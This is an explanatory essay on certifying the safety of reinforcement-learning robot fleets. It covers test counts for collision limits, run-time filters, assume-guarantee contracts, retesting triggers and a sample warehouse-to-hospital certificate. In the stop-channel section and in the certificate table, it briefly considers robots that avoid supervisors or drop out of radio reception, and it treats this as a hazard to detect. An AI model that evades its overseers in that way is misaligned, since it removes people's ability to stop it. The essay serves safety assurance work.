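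Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, work through a safety case for a single simulated delivery vehicle. One requirement is that it spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones, because their hazard analysis found that longer exposure could damage the cargo. The limit depends on the cargo, so switching to more delicate goods could invalidate the safety claim even if the vehicle drives exactly as before. This last point is an inference, since they don't discuss a change of use.

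### How many tests a menu needs

If each run has a collision probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

3,000 runs without a collision show that the collision probability is at most about 0.001. If each run covers one robot-hour, for example forty robots for 90 seconds, this just meets the limit of one collision per thousand robot-hours. A single collision during testing raises the number of runs needed to about 4,740. A hospital limit ten times stricter requires 30,000 clean runs. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) adopts a civil aviation target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ uncontrolled crashes per flight hour. Confirming that by testing alone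 would take 30 million flight hours without such a crash.

These numbers apply to one objective. With five reward weights at three levels each, there are 3⁵ = 243 objectives, which require 729,000 clean runs. Even then, some unsafe objectives could pass by luck. If all 243 had a true rate just above the limit, about 12 would pass. To be 95 percent confident in all of them at once, the company needs about 8,500 clean runs per objective, or 2.1 million in total.

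Testing each objective with every pairing of software versions multiplies the number of runs again. Five versions in the building make 15 pairings, and 3,000 runs for each combination of objective and pairing comes to 10.9 million. That many runs is feasible only in a simulator, so the safety case also needs evidence that the simulated robots and people behave like real ones.

The formula also averages over the tested situations. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, estimate success rates from trial runs and warn that these rates are not certified worst-case bounds, which would have to hold from every starting state. A fleet could pass 3,000 runs from random positions and still collide every time two robots start in one particular corner.

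### The settings between the tested ones

The 729,000 runs don't guarantee anything about the weights between the 243 tested points. In the earlier example, where two networks changed priority at slightly different linen weights, the robots would collide at 0.5 even though tests at 0.4 and 0.6 would find no collisions. The results of Slutzky and colleagues are a reason to take such sudden changes in behavior seriously.

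Drawing new weights at random for every run doesn't solve this. After 3,000 runs without a collision, the average collision rate over all weights is probably below 0.1 percent, but 1 percent of the weight settings could still have a collision rate of nearly 10 percent.

Worst-case search looks for those settings deliberately. An optimizer chooses the weights, starting positions and partners' behavior, runs the simulation, and moves toward whatever produced the closest approach. Near misses are useful because they show the optimizer which way to go long before anything collides. If the search finds even one more collision than the allowed rate predicts, testers can run thousands of ordinary tests at the settings that produced it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since the optimizer may have looked in the wrong places. Testers also can't count these runs toward the 3,000, because the optimizer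 didn't choose them at random.

A proof for the gaps needs a limit on how fast behavior changes. If the collision probability changes by at most L per unit of weight, then at a distance r from a tested setting it is at most

tested bound + L·r.

Suppose testers try a weight at 1, 1.5 and 2, so that no setting between 1 and 2 is more than 0.25 from a tested one. If the bound at each tested setting is 0.001 and the limit is 0.002, L can be at most 0.004.

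L is hard to find. One general argument compares the team's behavior at a tested setting and at a nearby one. If the probabilities of the team's joint actions differ by at most δ at each decision, two runs with matched randomness stay identical for T decisions with probability at least 1 − Tδ, so the collision probability can rise by at most Tδ. For a run of 1,000 decisions and a permitted rise of 0.001, δ can't exceed one in a million. A network that met this condition would barely respond to its reward weights, which defeats the purpose of having them. The bound is so strict because it treats every changed action as a possible collision. Applying it only to decisions about priority and speed near people might give a usable bound, but that is an inference.

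Formal verification is another possible approach. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) develops methods for checking several interacting neural networks with memory, provided that piecewise-linear constraints can describe the whole system. In principle, a verifier could treat the reward weights as another unknown input, so that one proof would cover a whole range of weights. Zhao and Li's weight cone also covers a range of weights, but it concerns return rather than collisions.

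The easiest solution is to let the owner select only the 243 tested settings, so that nobody has to prove anything about the others.

### Certifying the filter and the stop channel

A company can avoid much of this testing by certifying the parts that don't depend on the objective. In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. *GURU* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a simpler, verified component supervises a complex, unverified one and takes over near the edge of the safe range. The backup policy in MAMPS works in much the same way.

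ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the idea into requirements for a safety monitor, a switch, a recovery function and a component that manages their inputs. The standard lets a manufacturer upgrade the unverified component after certification with minimal changes to the approval. A policy with a new objective would be such an upgrade. The supervising parts still have to meet the assurance level a safety assessment sets, and the standard doesn't cover how hardware and software fit together. It was also written with drones in mind, so a warehouse company would be using it outside its intended field.

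No aviation standard for the learned policy itself is finished. The main document on machine learning is still a draft, targeted for December 31, 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) had given a target of June 2026. A separate analysis of what the document lacks for reinforcement learning isn't due until June 2027.

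Giacomossi and colleagues extend run-time assurance to a drone swarm. Each drone has a safety monitor on separate hardware, between the swarm's planning software and the flight controls. The monitor tracks the motors, battery, navigation and radio, and can limit the drone's speed, land it or send it home. It also broadcasts the drone's condition so that the others can take over its tasks. Their reliability model meets the 10⁻⁷ target only if the monitor catches more than 99.91 percent of flight-critical faults. As a rough check, if such a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 9 in 10,000, about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ faults per hour get through.

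The design is only a proposal, with no hardware or flight tests. Its three main safety rules deal with faulty equipment, so two working drones that steer toward each other because of a badly chosen reward would not break any of them. A fleet would also need a collision filter.

Copying one filter to every robot also copies its bugs, so the filters of two warehouse robots may fail in the same encounter. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that two navigation channels, each failing about once in 10,000 hours, fail together about once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, software faults shared by identical copies are the dominant concern about failures that aren't independent, and that the established defense is to use different designs.

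Testers can check a filter without testing each objective in turn by replacing the normal policy with one trained to cause collisions and seeing whether the filter still prevents them. If it does, an ordinary policy with new reward weights is unlikely to defeat it. This proposal is an inference from how filters work, and its value depends on how good the replacement policy is at causing collisions.

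The stop channel can have its own line in the certificate, because the time from command to braking doesn't depend on the reward. Testers should measure that time at the highest speed and heaviest load. They can also require a heartbeat, a radio signal without which the robot stops, so that robots can't evade the supervisor by taking a route without reception. The company would have to fit elevators with transmitters, or robots would stop inside them. Whether robots avoid supervisors within range still depends on the objective, so testers need to check this separately for each setting.

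### Contracts between robots

Suppose two robots, A and B, meet at a crossing, and the only unsafe outcome is that both go. If each robot's filter permits an action only when it is safe whatever the other robot does, both may wait forever. An assume-guarantee contract fixes this by specifying what each robot may assume about the other and what it must guarantee in return. If B guarantees that it will wait, A can assume this and drive through.

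Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) build shields from such contracts in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A program first proposes one promise for each agent and checks that together the promises imply the team's safety rule. It then looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent in each situation, such that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises and leads to another situation with such lists. If the starting situation has such lists, the program certifies all the promises together. This lets A's permission depend on B's promise, and B's on A's, without circular reasoning.

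In one task, a runner has to pass through two doors that stay open only while two other agents stand on pressure plates. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. The runner's shield can let it through the doors only once both partners promise to stay on their plates, because otherwise either one might walk away.

Adalat and colleagues prove that a team following certified lists never breaks the rule. The proof covers every combination of actions the lists permit, so it holds for any reward and any policy that follows them. The company can switch to a different certified contract when the objective changes, but only between episodes and from a starting state that the new contract covers. A fleet that never resets would first have to bring its robots to such a state, much as in the earlier example of switching between "A first" and "B first".

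Adalat and colleagues have so far tested the method only at small scale, on six simulated benchmarks. The door task has three agents on a 7 × 4 grid, and the standard warehouse task has two robots. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390. The method also needs a finite model that matches the environment exactly in everything that matters to the rule. The warehouse rule requires an empty robot to move out of the way of one carrying a requested shelf, so the result covers yielding but not physical impact.

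Klukas and Neary use contracts to swap team members. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit and a minimum probability of success, and any agent that meets it can do the job. They prove that if two components meet their own contracts and are compatible, the combination meets the combined contract. Their teams completed every final evaluation on three gridworld benchmarks, with five training runs each. But the theory assumes that only one subtask is in progress at a time and that idle agents never get in the way, and agents in their main example can share a cell. These assumptions rule out most of the ways delivery robots collide.

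*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a company can update a learned component without verifying the whole system again if the new component meets the same contracts and other interface requirements. But the contracts have to describe everything the rest of the system relies on. For example, a retrained robot may still yield at crossings, as its contract requires, but pass through doorways on a different side than before.

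A system can also satisfy its contracts and still be unsafe. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for estimating the probability that a system meets its contracts, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, so a run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. If a contract assumes that all other robots yield and the hospital brings in robots that don't, the contract could score 100 percent while robots collide. A certificate should therefore report how often the assumptions held.

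There is no general method yet for combining such proofs across arbitrary teams, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey focused on language-model agents.

### When to test again

*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists agents that join, leave, fail or receive new objectives as a remaining challenge for its design. A certificate can at least list such changes in advance and state which tests to repeat after each one. The triggers for retesting below are inferences from the experiments and examples described above, and they are separate from the changes that legally require a new approval.

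| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Reward weights outside the tested settings | Collision and supervisor-avoidance tests at the new weights |
| Retrained policy | All tests of the policy, but not the proof of the filter |
| Update to part of the fleet | Every pairing of old and new versions |
| Heavier load, new tires or a different floor | Stopping distance, the filter's braking rate and the stop command |
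| Another company's robots | Mixed-fleet tests and every assumption about partners |
| More robots than tested | Collision and deadlock tests at the new fleet size |

The list will miss some changes, so a trigger based on the robots' behavior also helps. If the filter used to intervene twice an hour and now intervenes ten times an hour, something has changed, even if nobody knows what. The company can then investigate before a case arises that the filter can't handle.

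### Tying the certificate to the machine

A list of permitted settings protects people only if the robots reject other settings. To enforce this, the manufacturer can put the reward weights in a file with the policy's version, the permitted partners, the maximum load and the building, and digitally sign the file with a secret key. The robot's controller checks the signature with a matching public key and does not run if anyone has altered the file. The signature proves where a setting came from, but not that the manufacturer tested it well. The file also needs an expiry date so that a setting later found to be dangerous does not stay valid indefinitely.

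Running the filter on its own computer, as in the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, protects it in a similar way, because a faulty policy update can't overwrite it. The motors could also accept only commands that the filter has signed, so a robot without its filter wouldn't move. Robots could broadcast signed version numbers and slow down when they meet an unknown partner.

These measures work well against mistakes and unauthorized shortcuts, but they can't stop a determined owner. Someone with the robot and enough skill can retrain the policy, replace the controller that checks signatures, and connect the motors directly to a new computer. The robot will still drive, but the certificate no longer applies, and test results for the original system don't limit what the altered one can do. Seals and logs can help establish what happened, but only if someone inspects the robot. A company that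 sells only coordination software has even less control, because the buyer supplies the brakes, sensors and stop button.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is an invented example for the forty warehouse robots, and the judgments in the last column are inferences. In the example, the company moves twelve robots to the hospital, keeps their hardware the same, and gives them a new objective that favors urgent samples.

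| Line | Warehouse certificate | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Collision limit | At most one per thousand robot-hours, with 95 percent confidence for each setting | **Lapses:** the hospital needs its own limit and tests |
| Objectives | 243 listed settings of five reward weights | **Lapses:** the new objective isn't listed |
| Partners | Robots with the same software, and trained pickers on foot | **Lapses:** patients, visitors, beds and perhaps other robots |
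| Place and fleet size | One building without elevators, with 10 to 40 robots | **Lapses:** twelve is within the range, but the building is new |
| Braking | At least 2 meters per second squared with up to 50 kilograms | **Check again:** stands if the load and floor allow the same braking |
| Filter proof | Robots that all use the filter don't hit each other, if the motion model is correct | Stands, once someone has checked its assumptions |
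| Hazards the filter covers | Robots, shelves and people on foot | **Lapses:** beds and drip lines are missing |
| Stop response | Braking starts within 0.2 seconds of receiving a command | Stands |
| Stop signal | Reception throughout the warehouse, and robots stop after one second without it | **Lapses in part:** the automatic stop stands, but the reception map doesn't |
| Supervisor avoidance | Routes don't change when a supervisor is present, at every listed setting | **Lapses:** the objective and the supervisors are new |
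| Binding | The controller accepts only signed settings | Stands until someone replaces the controller |

The lines of the certificate that survive a change of objective describe hardware, a proof and a lock. Most of what patients would care about has to be established again. If the hospital sets its limit at 0.1 collisions per thousand robot-hours, the company needs 30,000 collision-free robot-hours for each setting. Twelve robots working ten hours a day would take 250 days to log them, so even with a good simulator, the hospital would do well to ask for very few settings.
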